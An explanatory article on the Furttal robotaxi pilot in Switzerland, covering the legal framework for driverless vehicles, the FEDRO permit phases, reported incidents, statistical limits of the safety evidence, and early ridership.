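But too much caution holds up traffic and can also be dangerous. The motorist who offered the gap may lose patience and drive on just as the robotaxi sets off. Drivers behind do not expect a car to stand still in front of an open gap, or to brake as early for a narrow stretch of road as the Ariya did on SRF's ride. Liu said that if the minibus braked hard as a precaution every time a car cut in, it would sooner or later injure its passengers or cause a collision with the vehicle behind. The bus in Schaffhausen had its one collision in much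 this way.

With nobody at the wheel, the robotaxi would have had to wait until it recognised a gap by itself or an operator in the control centre helped it. An operator who looks after four cars can do this only if the cars do not get stuck too often.

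## What does Swiss law permit, and why is someone still at the wheel?

Swiss law has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads since 1 March 2025, as long as an operator supervises them. A new chapter of the Road Traffic Act came into force that day. The Swiss government, the Federal Council (Schweizerischer Bundesrat), set out the details in an ordinance that took effect at the same time, the *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024). By August 2026 no vehicle had type approval under the new rules and no canton had approved an area for driverless vehicles, according to Sauvain's *Robotaxis in Switzerland*. Every Swiss project, including iamo, was running on a trial permit instead.

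Safety drivers remain behind the wheel in the Furttal because the organisers chose to keep them, not because the law requires it. FEDRO's permit would let the organisers remove the drivers once they had proved that the cars can manage without them, but they have decided not to do this with the present cars.

### The three permitted uses

The Road Traffic Act, available in its current version on the legal database LexFind, requires drivers to be in control of their vehicle at all times. The new chapter lets the government relax this duty when an automation system does the driving, and the ordinance covers three cases:

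- On motorways with separate carriageways, the driver of an approved Level 3 car may let go of the wheel and stop watching the traffic constantly. The driver still has to take over on request, or when the system obviously can no longer drive safely.
- In specially approved car parks, a car may drive itself between a drop-off point and a parking space without its driver being present or watching it. The company that runs the car park has to make sure that the area is monitored. Barriers or other boundaries have to separate these areas from ordinary roads, pavements and cycle paths.
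- Driverless vehicles may travel within an approved operating area under the supervision of an operator.

Robotaxis belong in the last group. The ordinance defines a driverless vehicle as one designed to complete at least some journeys from start to finish without a driver present. A converted Ariya could therefore qualify even though it has a steering wheel and pedals.

The motorway rule has had little practical effect either. Production cars still reach Level 2 at most, according to Blick's *Autonomes Fahren in der Schweiz*. Maja Ouertani, who heads vehicle safety at FEDRO, told Blick that Switzerland was open to Level 3 cars, but that manufacturers first had to supply the technical evidence and obtain approval.

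### What an operator does

The car does the driving. When it proposes a manoeuvre, the operator checks it and either confirms it or proposes a different one. The operator can also trigger what the ordinance calls a risk-minimising manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. After such a stop, the operator speaks to the passengers and may let the car continue only once the cause of the stop is gone. The operator must call the police immediately after an accident on a public road.

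At the roundabout where the Ariya did not recognise a motorist's wave, an operator might have seen the gesture in the camera images and proposed driving on. The system would still have had to find a safe path and follow it.

Operators need a driving licence for the type of vehicle they supervise and training from its manufacturer, and they may not drink alcohol before or during work. They must work in Switzerland, either in a control centre or inside the vehicle, so a foreign technology company cannot supervise its Swiss cars from its headquarters. The ordinance does not limit how many vehicles one operator may supervise, but applicants must show that they have enough qualified people.

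Anyone who drives such a vehicle manually, from inside or by remote control, is legally its driver, not an operator. The vehicle may switch between automated and manual driving only when it is standing still. That rule does not fit the Furttal pilot, where the safety driver can take the wheel of a moving car at any moment, but a trial permit can set such rules aside.

### Two approvals for a regular service

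A company that wants to run driverless vehicles permanently needs one approval for the vehicle and another for the area. Separate rules on carrying paying passengers also apply.

Authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area issue the vehicle approval, and Switzerland recognises it. The manufacturer must declare the conditions for which it designed the system. Under those conditions, the system must handle all relevant traffic situations, obey traffic rules, detect when it is reaching its limits and respond safely to a serious fault. FEDRO can waive type approval in special individual cases if the applicant proves a comparable level of safety.

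The canton where the company registers the vehicle decides on the operating area. The company must describe the routes and their difficult spots, its plan for using operators, and the radio connection, which has to be reliable throughout the area. The canton then checks whether the vehicles can handle these roads by themselves without obstructing traffic, and whether the plans adequately consider pedestrians and cyclists. Even if everything is in order, the canton can refuse for local reasons, such as its transport planning or the quality of life in a residential area.

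If the area extends into another canton, that canton must agree, and FEDRO must agree to any use of national roads. Under federal law, municipalities must be consulted but have no veto. A regular service like iamo would probably need a decision from the canton of Zurich and consent from Aargau, after both had consulted their municipalities.

In December 2025, FEDRO issued guidance to help the cantons, the *Weisungen über die Genehmigung von Einsatzbereichen für führerlose Fahrzeuge*. It includes a spreadsheet for assessing an area step by step. Officials divide the roads into sections and junctions and rate how critical each one is. They are supposed to include places that a human driver would find easy but an automated system might not. Then they check whether the vehicle can manage each type of road and each difficult spot.

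For this last check, the officials do not test the vehicle but rely mainly on written confirmation from the manufacturer or its importer, supported by the type approval. This keeps the work manageable for a cantonal office with little experience of automated driving, but makes the result depend heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence. FEDRO can do some checking later, since it can demand access to the software, relevant training data and test scenarios.

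Overly cautious driving can also lead to the suspension of a company's approval. Under the ordinance, the canton suspends an approval if vehicles keep making unusual manoeuvres that seriously obstruct traffic, or if such obstruction is foreseeable. This rule could apply to a robotaxi that regularly stopped at roundabouts despite open gaps, even if it never hit anything.

Cantons do not have to assess applications until 1 March 2028, because the ordinance gives them three years to prepare. FEDRO's guidance is not binding, so cantons may apply it differently. Sauvain expects the first cases to show how long the procedure takes and how far the cantons' judgements differ.

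### Why a trial is easier to start

For a trial, FEDRO can approve a vehicle without type approval, allow exceptions to road traffic law, and let driverless vehicles operate without set routes. The trial must end after a fixed time and produce new knowledge about the technology or its use.

| | Regular approval | Trial permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European authorities on the vehicle, the canton on the area | usually FEDRO |
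| Vehicle | needs type approval, with rare exceptions | can be a prototype without it |
| Exceptions to traffic law | very limited | possible if road safety remains assured |
| Purpose | regular service | new findings |
| Duration | no fixed end in the ordinance | limited |
| Reporting | safety incidents, and data on request | all trial data and a final report |

FEDRO's *Pilot schemes* requires a final report within six months of a trial's end. If iamo runs for the full length of its permit, its report will be due by the end of May 2030. The Road Traffic Act requires FEDRO to publish the report.

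FEDRO's *FAQ automatisiertes Fahren* states that trials are not riskier for being able to depart from the normal rules, because every permit depends on road safety remaining assured. FEDRO's older page, *Pilot trials*, openly accepts some remaining risk, as long as it is justifiable, and requires applicants to take suitable measures to make up for any legal rules they can't meet. In the Furttal, the most obvious of these measures is the safety driver.

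### Who is liable

The existing liability rules also apply to automated vehicles. According to ASTRA, drivers are in principle not liable while the system is temporarily driving, so manufacturers' liability will probably become more important. Drivers remain responsible if they ignore a request to take over or an obvious defect. People in a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals are generally not responsible for the driving.

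Under Article 58 of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries and damage from its operation, even if the driver did nothing wrong. The keeper is the person or company that has control of the vehicle and usually registers it. An injured cyclist in the Furttal would normally claim from the keeper's insurer, which could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if it suspected a software fault. Blick's simpler summary of Level 3, that the carmaker is liable after an accident and the driver is not, leaves out the keeper.

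The FAQ does not discuss safety drivers. Their job is to watch the road the whole time, unlike the driver of a Level 3 car on the motorway, so a safety driver who overlooked an obvious danger would probably find it harder to blame the system.

The Road Traffic Act requires automated vehicles to carry a recorder that nobody can switch off. It logs when the system starts and stops driving, emergency manoeuvres, serious faults and the software version. In driverless vehicles it also logs the operator's commands and any loss of connection. Police and courts can read the data to establish what happened in an accident. Under the ordinance, keepers face fines if they neglect duties such as maintaining the system, and operators face fines if they deliberately breach theirs.

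### What FEDRO approved for the Furttal

The iamo permit runs from 5 November 2025 to 30 November 2029. It initially covered two Ariyas and provides for two more of the same type. The service that opened in September 2026 is much smaller than the one described in FEDRO's overview of 18 June.

| | Permit | Public service at opening |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | up to four | three |
| Stops | about 460 | just under 100 |
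| Municipalities | nine | four |
| Passengers | from phase 2, without a safety driver | with a safety driver |

The permit covers 221 km of roads, probably with each direction counted separately.

Unusually, the permit lets the cars drive themselves at up to 80 km/h but limits a person driving one by hand in the operating area to 60 km/h on dry roads and 45 km/h in rain. FEDRO does not explain why in its overview. The conversion may have affected how the cars handle under manual control, though the converted bus in Arbon may go 80 km/h with a person driving and only 30 km/h when it drives itself.

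This is awkward for the safety drivers. If one takes over at 80 km/h on an open road, the car has to slow to 60 km/h, or to not much more than 40 km/h in rain, which drivers behind may not expect.

### Four phases

FEDRO's plan removes human supervision in stages.

| Phase | Supervision | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a safety driver at the wheel of every car | the permit |
| 2 | one operator for each car, from a distance | proof that the cars can safely handle the dynamic driving task without human help |
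| 3 | two operators for four cars | further proof of mature technology and road safety, and a suitable organisation |
| 4 | two operators for a larger number of cars, with up to four cars each | an organisation that can manage this |

In phase 1 the safety driver watches the car constantly. FEDRO's overview does not specify how the organisers should prove the cars are ready for phase 2, such as by driving a certain distance without an intervention.

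In the second phase, a remote operator replaces the person in the car. Each operator's only job is to watch one car and look after its passengers if necessary. Two operators may share four cars only after this has worked safely.

The step from the first phase to the second is bigger in the Furttal than in the trials with the LOXO van in Bern and the bus in Arbon. Under those plans, the safety driver first moves to the passenger seat, still able to step in, while an operator takes over supervision. The Furttal and AmiGo plans have no such intermediate step. Sauvain writes that LOXO's deliveries already run with nobody behind the wheel, but somebody may still be sitting in the passenger seat.

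If a robotaxi gets stuck and blocks the road, the permit allows a remote driver to steer it to a safe place by the shortest route, at no more than 5 km/h. The low limit makes sense because images take time to reach the remote driver and commands take time to reach the car. If the total delay is half a second, a car travels 70 centimetres at 5 km/h before it responds, but 11 metres at 80 km/h. PostBus's similar permit for AmiGo is stricter and allows remote driving only in steps of 50 centimetres.

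FEDRO has also published a study on remote driving, which covers how much network delay a remote driver can handle, how to filter out false alarms and what skills the job requires, according to SAAM's interview with the project leads.

### When supervision begins to save labour

Taking the safety driver out of the car saves no labour by itself. The table shows how many people it takes to supervise four cars and how many hours they work in total if the cars run 16 hours a day, not counting breaks and shift changes.

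| Phase | People supervising four cars | Supervision hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
| 4, with one operator | 1 | 16 |

Supervision hours start to fall in phase 3, when the number of supervisors drops by half. With the current three cars and four-hour service, the first two phases would each need 12 hours of supervision a day. Two operators could cover the same service with eight hours of work in total, and one operator could cover it with four.

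The final phase may reduce staffing less than it seems to. FEDRO describes it as two operators for an unspecified number of cars, with each operator able to look after up to four. If two operators always have to be on duty, reaching that ratio requires a fleet of eight. The permit covers only four Ariyas, and phase 3 already assigns two operators to four cars. The last row of the table applies only if FEDRO lets one operator work alone.

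A safety driver can also do things that an operator in a control centre can't, such as steering round an obstacle, helping a passenger with a jammed seat belt, or driving a faulty car back to the depot. Without a safety driver, the project needs a remote driver on call and somebody who can reach a stranded car. In phase 3, four cars need two fewer supervisors than before, but there is no saving if two people have to be available for these other jobs. Even then, phase 4 with a single operator would save one post.

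A larger fleet makes this easier, because one breakdown team can look after many cars. With 40 cars and one operator for every four, ten operators would replace 40 safety drivers. Even with another ten people per shift for breakdowns and passenger support, the company would need half as many people as before. A pilot with three or four cars can test whether such supervision works, but it can hardly show the full saving.

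The Arbon trial shows that a driverless vehicle can still have staff. In the trial's last step, an operator will supervise the bus remotely and an attendant will stay on board to inform and assist passengers, which is more staff than an ordinary bus has.

### Why these cars will keep their safety drivers

When FEDRO issued the permit, the partners planned to test the cars without safety drivers before opening the service. In *Between a breakthrough and key security issues*, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) still expected the cars to carry passengers without a driver before the end of 2026. Watson reported that by the time the service opened, project leader Christine Mauelshagen had ruled this out for the current prototypes because it would take too much effort.

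She did not explain what the effort would involve, but the approval rules suggest an answer. According to ASTRA, a Level 3 or 4 vehicle without type approval needs an accredited Swiss test centre to check its safety and roadworthiness. The checks include component tests and test drives. A safety driver can take over if something fails. Without one, the organisers would have to show that the converted car can handle a failure alone, and they would be doing this for only three or four cars. If a manufacturer builds a vehicle in larger numbers, much of the same evidence could serve many customers.

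The decision also leaves the Ariyas in phase 1. They can still provide experience of Swiss traffic and show how people use the service, but they will not be used to test whether one operator can supervise several cars. Unless the organisers change their minds, that will be tested only with the minibuses.

It is unclear whether FEDRO amended the permit before passengers boarded. The June 2026 overview places passengers in phase 2, and the Keystone-SDA report on the opening does not mention a change. FEDRO may have agreed to one over the summer, or it may not have needed to. The overview uses "must" for the proof of safety and "may" for the speed limits, but says only that passengers "will" ride from phase 2. This may describe the organisers' plan at the time rather than a ban on earlier rides.

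Carrying passengers with a safety driver on board is a smaller step than the original plan. A person in the car can take over immediately, while a remote operator would depend on a radio connection and could only propose a manoeuvre or stop the car. FEDRO would have had little reason to object on safety grounds, provided the safety drivers did their job.

### The planned minibuses

Unlike the Ariyas, the minibuses are supposed to run without a safety person on board, under supervision from Eurobus's control centre. The organisers have not announced a starting date or the number of vehicles.

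FEDRO's overview mentions only the Ariyas, so the minibuses will probably need an addition to the existing permit or a new one. They may also have to start from the first phase. Experience with the cars should help, since the roads and stops are the same, but a minibus is a different size and has its sensors in different places, so the organisers would have to prove that it can handle the traffic too.

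The pilot could run short of time. The Ariyas began driving in the valley in August 2025 and took just over 13 months to carry their first passengers, even with safety drivers. If the minibuses started in early 2027 and needed as long, they would carry passengers in spring 2028. That would leave about a year and a half to get through the phases without a safety driver before the permit runs out.

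By then a regular approval might be an alternative, because from March 2028 the cantons will have to assess applications. But the minibus would need European type approval first, and by August 2026 no vehicle had obtained the approval required for driverless use in Switzerland.

### Driverless shuttles at Zurich Airport

In early September 2026, two automated staff shuttles at Zurich Airport made their first trips without a safety person on board, a step the Furttal pilot has postponed. Both projects use technology from WeRide.

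The airport began the project in March 2025. Over the next year and a half, the two buses covered more than 15,000 km, according to Moneycab's *Flughafen Zürich*. They follow a fixed route that crosses no aircraft taxiways. Staff from the airport services company Swissport and the transport company Krummen Kerzers now watch them from a remote control room and can step in.

At the start of each new stage, the airport ran the buses without passengers before letting its employees board. Watson's *Am Flughafen Zürich fahren neu Shuttlebusse ohne Sicherheitsperson* reported that the airport planned about four weeks of empty trips after removing the safety drivers. The Furttal partners originally planned a similar sequence.

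The shuttles show that WeRide's technology can run in Switzerland with nobody on board to take over, but in a much easier setting. They carry employees along a fixed route on a restricted site. If that route were three kilometres long, 15,000 km would mean 5,000 trips along it, while the same distance would cover the Furttal's 221 km only about 68 times. A car in the valley therefore drives any single stretch of road far less often, and it also has to deal with schoolchildren, cyclists and motorists who have never seen a robotaxi.

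The legal position of the airport shuttles is probably different too. FEDRO's June 2026 overview does not list them among the trials on Swiss roads, presumably because they stay within the airport grounds. Success at the airport would not count as the proof the organisers need for the Furttal, although WeRide may be able to use some of what it learned there.

Safety drivers may end up supervising vehicles remotely. The airport has already retrained its safety drivers to supervise the buses from the control room. Each is later supposed to watch several buses at once, which the airport hopes will help with an expected shortage of skilled workers. With only two buses, this can reduce the number of supervisors on duty by at most one. The shuttles are due to run until the end of 2026, and the airport and its partners are considering whether to continue.

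## How safe has the trial been?

No injury in or around an iamo car has been publicly reported. The one known collision in the Furttal happened on 26 February 2026, seven months before the service opened, when a driver hit the back of a test car standing in a queue. The project reports no safety-relevant incidents in the first month of passenger service. But the cars gave only about 100 rides that month, far too few to compare them with human drivers, and every ride had a safety driver at the wheel.

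### Eleven months of test drives

Christine Mauelshagen said that interventions became less frequent during the test drives, Watson reported, but she gave no figures. Her remark is still the only public account of the interventions.

Her two examples, smoother driving and lane corrections, may differ a lot in seriousness. A driver who presses the accelerator because the car is going too slowly only makes the ride smoother, while one who corrects the steering may have prevented a scrape with an oncoming lorry or may just have felt too close to the kerb. Without a breakdown by cause, outsiders can't tell whether the serious interventions became rarer or only the trivial ones.

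They would also need to know the distance driven. If the drivers stepped in 20 times over 200 km one week and 10 times over 50 km the next, the number of interventions would halve but the rate per kilometre would double.

blue News' *GO! Conducts an Autonomous Vehicle Test on Swiss Roads* (2026) describes a ride that Raphael Murri, a professor of automotive engineering at Bern University of Applied Sciences, took in one of the cars in Regensdorf in July. When a lorry had stopped in the road, the car detected that it had room to pass and that nothing was coming, signalled and drove round, which Murri called perfect. He was less happy when the car stopped a full car length before the line at a traffic light, and said he would get a little nervous driving behind it. Drivers behind the car are the most likely to suffer if it is too cautious, but a single ride can't show how often it does either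 of these things.

### The collision in February

On 30 November 2026, under the Freedom of Information Act, FEDRO released an overview of events in Swiss trials of automated vehicles. It covers March 2025 to November 2026. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, has published entries based on it.

According to The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal*, the safety driver was behind the wheel when the car was struck. The collision caused property damage but no injuries, and the police were called. FEDRO did not record whether the car was in automated mode. Keystone-SDA's report just before the opening does not mention the collision.

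A driver who hits a car standing in a queue is usually at fault, but the car's driving mode can still matter, as a collision in Gothenburg in May 2026 showed. An automated bus was about an hour into its first day with passengers when an oncoming tour bus passed close to the centre line. The safety driver braked lightly, and the system then braked hard, stopping the bus from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds. A tram about 12 metres behind hit the bus at about 22 km/h, according to The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg*. The operator, Vy, concluded that the tram had probably followed too closely, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic.

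The system may have contributed if the car in the Furttal had only just stopped, and more sharply than the queue required. If the car had already been standing for half a minute, it hardly matters who or what had stopped it. This second explanation fits FEDRO's brief description better, but the car's data would settle the question.

### AmiGo and the other Swiss trials

The Machine Record's entries include three more events from the same overview, all in other trials.

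| Date in 2026 | Trial | What happened | Who was driving | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | iamo, Furttal | somebody drove into the back of the car in a queue | not stated | property damage |
| 8 May | automated bus, Arbon | the bus scraped a wall in the old town | not stated | small scratch |
| 19 May | LOXO, Bern | the test vehicle touched a parked vehicle while reversing into a space | a remote driver | property damage |
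| 10 November | AmiGo, eastern Switzerland | a reversing vehicle touched the moving test car | the safety driver | injury and property damage |

None of the four is a confirmed collision in automated mode. In two cases, including the only one in the Furttal, FEDRO left open whether the vehicle was in automated mode, so a collision in that mode can't be ruled out.

The two events in May were minor. In Arbon, the cooling fins of a test bus's lidar unit touched a building, according to The Machine Record's *The lidar cooling fins of a self-driving test bus*. In Bern, a remotely steered vehicle touched a parked one while a safety driver sat behind the wheel, according to The Machine Record's *A remotely driven LOXO test vehicle touched a parked vehicle*. The Bern collision is relevant to remote driving, which the Furttal permit allows only for moving a stranded car, but not to how well the automated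 system drives.

The AmiGo collision is the only one of the four in which somebody was hurt. The Machine Record's *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle* classes the injury as minor, although FEDRO did not state who was hurt or how badly. The safety driver was driving by hand, and nobody knows whether the automated system would have noticed the reversing vehicle sooner, so the collision should not count for or against the system.

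AmiGo's cars have driven themselves on public roads since 1 June 2026, with safety drivers but no passengers, according to PostAuto's *AmiGo project update summer 2026* (2026). Marc Rüder, the trial's head of operations, told journalists who rode along that summer that the cars had not had a single dent since 1 June. The November collision ended that record for the trial as a whole.

The journalists also saw a safety driver step in. The car stopped for a woman who was standing at the roadside looking at her phone. She waved it on, but it did not move until the safety driver pressed the accelerator, according to blue News' *In Altstätten, SG, robotaxis are already a common sight on the streets*. Rüder said the car still had to learn that it may go if a person stays at the roadside for a while. AmiGo uses Baidu's technology, so trouble with pedestrians waving cars on is not limited to WeRide's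 vehicles.

Rüder also said that the cars now approach junctions more slowly. At first they approached rather fast and then slowed down, which he considered uncomfortable but never dangerous.

### The first month with passengers

Mauelshagen told Keystone-SDA, in a report published by Watson, that the cars completed 20 rides on the opening day and the safety drivers reported no incidents. After a month, the total had reached about 100, according to Head Topics' *Robotaxis im Furttal* and Rychlewska's *Robotaxis im Furttal absolvieren rund 100 Fahrten* (2026). Head Topics also reported that there had still been no safety-relevant incidents and that users praised the cars' calm driving.

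The good safety record therefore comes from the project itself. It is plausible, since FEDRO's overview runs into November and a collision with a passenger on board would have been hard to hide from the valley's curious residents, though a near miss would be much easier to overlook.

The project has not explained what it counts as "safety-relevant". In Schaffhausen, Swiss Transit Lab used the term for a collision in which a car clipped its bus's bumper, injuring nobody. By that standard, the February collision in the Furttal would count, though it happened long before the month in question. It is less clear whether the organisers would count an emergency stop, or a moment when the safety driver grabbed the wheel just in time.

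### What 100 rides can prove

Under the statistical rule of three, if no incidents have occurred in n trials, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

To see why, suppose every ride has the same probability p of an incident, and that one ride does not affect another. The chance that a single ride goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n rides in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have a chance of only 5%:

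(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The 95% upper bound on the incident rate was around 15% after the 20 rides on the opening day, and is 3% for 100 rides. If 3% of rides led to an incident, the project would still have had about a 5% chance of a month without any. If the true rate were 1%, the chance would be 37%.

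The real incident rate is probably far below 3% per trip, which is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record. A rate near 3% would be terrible, because a robotaxi making ten trips a day would have an incident every three or four days.

The calculation also assumes that the rides are representative of future rides. The first 100 took place between one and five in the afternoon in early autumn, in the four municipalities with the simplest traffic, so they cannot be used to calculate a bound for rides on a January evening in Regensdorf. A major software update would also weaken the result, because the new version might handle some situations worse.

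### From rides to kilometres

Road safety statistics usually relate crashes to distance travelled. The partners have not published how far the cars have driven, so the distance has to be guessed. If the average ride was 4 km, passengers travelled about 400 km in the first month. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the incident rate of one per 133 km, which is far too high to be evidence of safety.

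The test drives add some evidence, but not enough to establish how safe the trial has been. If three cars had each driven themselves 100 km every day from the start of the permit to the end of October 2026, which is probably an overestimate, they would have covered about 108,000 km. With no known injury over that distance, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one per 36,000 km.

Human drivers do much better than that. In 2025, 214 people died and 3,935 were seriously injured on Swiss roads, according to Swissinfo's *Fewer deaths, more injuries recorded on Swiss roads*. If motor vehicles in Switzerland cover roughly 65 billion km a year, that is about one person killed or seriously injured for every 16 million km.

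To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than this, the project's cars would have to drive three times that distance, about 47 million km, without a death or serious injury. Three cars driving 100 km a day each would take more than 400 years.

This comparison is rough. The Swiss figures count people rather than crashes, and one crash can injure several people. They also include cyclists who fell with no car involved, and the distance includes motorway driving, which the Furttal cars don't do. A comparison that included crashes with minor injuries, which are more common, would need less driving, but still millions of kilometres. A pilot of this size can't cover that distance before its permit ends in 2029.

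### Why Waymo's record does not settle it

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven far enough for such comparisons. It analysed more than 270 million miles (about 435 million km) that its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel up to June 2026. It found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

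Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference over 435 million km. At the rough Swiss rate calculated above, about 28 people would be killed or seriously injured over that distance, and crashes with any injury are more frequent still. The main uncertainty is in the comparison, because Waymo did it themselves and had to decide which human drivers count as comparable, for instance on what kinds of road and in which cities.

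The result is good evidence that a robotaxi can be safer than a human driver. It doesn't show that the Furttal cars are, because WeRide uses different software, sensors and maps, and the valley's village streets and country roads differ from those of the American cities where Waymo operates. Waymo's own safety record on one type of road may not hold on another. Pejakovic (2026) reported in *Waymo zieht fahrerlose Robotaxis von US-Autobahnen ab* that the company withdrew its driverless cars from American motorways in November 2026. Several had driven into a closed construction area, according to Fortune, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

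Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, have a much worse record. By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about 1.3 million km, or one per 92,000 km, according to *Fahren Teslas Robotaxis sicherer wie Menschen* (Abgottspon, 2026). Tesla estimates that human drivers have a minor crash every 370,000 km. Another estimate, based on data from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, is one every 800,000 km. Tesla's robotaxis therefore crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers, depending on the estimate.

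Fourteen crashes are enough for only a rough estimate. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between one crash per 55,000 km and one per 170,000 km, which is still worse than either human benchmark. But the comparison may also be unfair because Tesla had to report bumps at walking pace, many of which a human driver would never report.

Tesla and Waymo both run robotaxis in American cities, but their records support opposite conclusions about how safe robotaxis are, so a passenger in Otelfingen can't learn much from either company about the safety of a WeRide car.

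### What the safety driver hides

A month without collisions in the Furttal reflects the performance of both the car and the safety driver. Suppose the system makes a mistake that would lead to a collision once in 1,000 rides, and the safety driver catches 95% of these mistakes. There would be one collision in 20,000 rides, compared with 20 without the driver. At the current rate of about 100 rides a month, it would take more than 16 years on average for a collision to happen, and the project team would probably describe the system as very safe until then.

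Interventions are therefore better evidence than collisions, and they matter for the proof that FEDRO demands before the safety drivers can leave. But the number of interventions also depends on how much the drivers trust the car. A nervous driver may take over in situations that the car would have handled well. After months in the same car, drivers learn to trust it and wait longer, so interventions would fall even if the software had not changed. This could explain part of the decline Mauelshagen described, though the cars probably also improved, since engineers were updating the software and the map.

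WeRide can partly solve this problem by rerunning the scene in its simulation without the intervention, to see whether the driver prevented a collision or was merely cautious because the car would have stopped in time. The result is uncertain because the simulation relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but it is much more informative than a count of interventions alone.

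### What FEDRO could publish

The most useful addition would be the monthly distance driven in automated mode, which should not be difficult to publish. AustriaTech's *Monitoringbericht 2023 Automatisierte Mobilitaet in Oesterreich* lists test distances for each type of vehicle, including 1,021 km for automated passenger vehicles and 280 km for automated minibuses. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2025), reported about 430 trips and 2,100 km in automated mode for its shuttle trial in two German cities. Swiss Transit Lab has also published such figures before, reporting more than 400 hours of use and 2,000 automated kilometres after four months in Schaffhausen, according to Greater Zurich Area.

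FEDRO could also state the driving mode for every collision, at the moment of impact and shortly before. Otherwise, a crash can be recorded as manual because the safety driver took the wheel too late to prevent it. *Tesla meldet 14 Unfälle und schwärzt Ursachen*, in auto motor und sport, explains that NHTSA's reporting rules address this by covering at least the 30 seconds before a crash. Companies must file a first report within five days of learning of a crash, while the public learned of the Furttal collision after nine months.

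The car's mandatory recorder also logs collisions, but only while the automated system is switched on, according to the ordinance text published by FEDRO. If a driver takes over just before an impact, the log may show the end of automated driving but not the collision. FEDRO would then have to combine the log with other data from the car to identify the collision.

Useful figures on interventions are harder to publish because the organisers would first have to agree on what counts as an intervention. Even sorting them into three groups would help: those made for comfort or traffic flow, those made to get a stuck car moving, and those that prevented a likely collision. FEDRO could then publish a rate per 1,000 km for each group.

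Trial operators already have to report regularly and without glossing over problems. FEDRO publishes the reports but protects trade secrets, according to the 2022 Bulletin article *Ist automatisiertes Fahren praxistauglich*. FEDRO's *Findings from pilot trials with automated vehicles* states that the organisers alone are responsible for the contents. Austria has the same weakness, since its transport ministry, BMIMI, relies entirely on the testers' own statements in its collection of test reports for 2025 and includes only the parts they marked as publishable when they applied.

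Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee openness either. Tesla blacks out most descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders can count the crashes but often can't tell what went wrong. NHTSA warns against simple comparisons between companies, because they differ in their fleets, distances driven, operating areas and the data they can collect.

First reports can also be incomplete. Tesla listed a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then months later changed the entry to show an injury with hospital treatment. FEDRO's overview came out less than three weeks after the AmiGo collision, so its entry for that collision in particular needs an update on who was hurt and how badly.

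## Who rides, what does it cost, and could it pay?

Passengers booked about 100 rides in the first month, or roughly one per car per afternoon. An 8 km trip costs CHF 7.74, about a fifth of the recommended taxi fare, and public money and SBB cover almost all the remaining cost of the service. A driverless version could cost less per passenger than a lightly used bus, but only if each car carried several times as many people an hour as it does now and each operator supervised more than one car.

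### One ride per car per afternoon

Watson reported that the three cars completed 20 rides on the opening day and that 750 people had registered in the app. By the end of the first month, passengers had booked about 100 rides, according to Rychlewska, who described the service as busy in a Keystone-SDA report of 4 November 2026. Head Topics, an aggregator that rewrites other outlets' news, adds that 1,450 people had registered and about 1,700 had downloaded the app, attributing the registration figure to project leader Christine Mauelshagen. No newer figures had appeared by early December.

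The monthly total doesn't show how steeply ridership fell after the first day. If the first month had 30 days, the remaining 80 rides were spread over 29 days, an average of fewer than three a day. Three cars in service for four hours a day provide 12 car-hours.

| | Rides per day | Rides per car-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 20 | 1.7 |
| Next 29 days | about 2.8 | about 0.23 |

After the opening, each car therefore waited on average more than four hours of service time for its next ride, which is hard to reconcile with the word "busy". If an average ride covers 4 km at 30 km/h, it takes eight minutes, and the fleet carried passengers for about 22 minutes out of 12 car-hours.

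A booking fault on the weekend of 17 and 18 October explains little of this. Head Topics reported that passengers temporarily could not make new bookings, but leaving out both days raises the average only to 3.0 rides a day. Head Topics also mentions isolated problems with the booking system in the early days, which may have mattered more. The partners have not published how many requests the app turned down or how often one of the three cars was out of service, so some of the missing rides may reflect a lack of cars rather than a lack of interest.

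The opening day was probably unusual in the other direction. The first passenger went to Boppelsen and straight back, so he was just trying out the car. Once the novelty wears off, a service depends on people who need to get somewhere. Mauelshagen said a few passengers already use the cars regularly, but she gave no number.

Registrations are an even weaker measure of demand. Even if each of the 100 bookings came from a different person, 93% of those registered did not book a ride. Registration is free and open to journalists, transport planners and people from other parts of Switzerland. One booking can cover up to three people, so the number of passengers may be well above 100, but the published figures do not separate bookings from passengers.

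### What four hours a day do to demand

The robotaxis run from 13:00 to 17:00, which misses most of rush hour, although Corriere del Ticino's *Arrivano i robotaxi anche in Svizzera* (2026) describes these hours as rush hour. SBB most wants to learn about trips to and from stations, but a commuter who takes the train from Otelfingen at seven in the morning and returns at half past five cannot use a robotaxi for either trip.

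Short hours also discourage trips that begin within them. Somebody who rides to a friend's house at four and stays for dinner has to find another way back. A family that needs a car in the mornings and evenings will already own one, and will probably use it in the afternoon too. The service runs for a sixth of the day, but it may well attract less than a sixth of the demand that an all-day service would.

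When Swiss Transit Lab presented the project to residents in January 2025, it used a slogan promising a comfortable trip by public transport "jederzeit" (at any time). Corriere del Ticino reports that passengers can now book no more than 24 hours ahead. This limit makes it harder to rely on the cars for appointments such as weekly physiotherapy.

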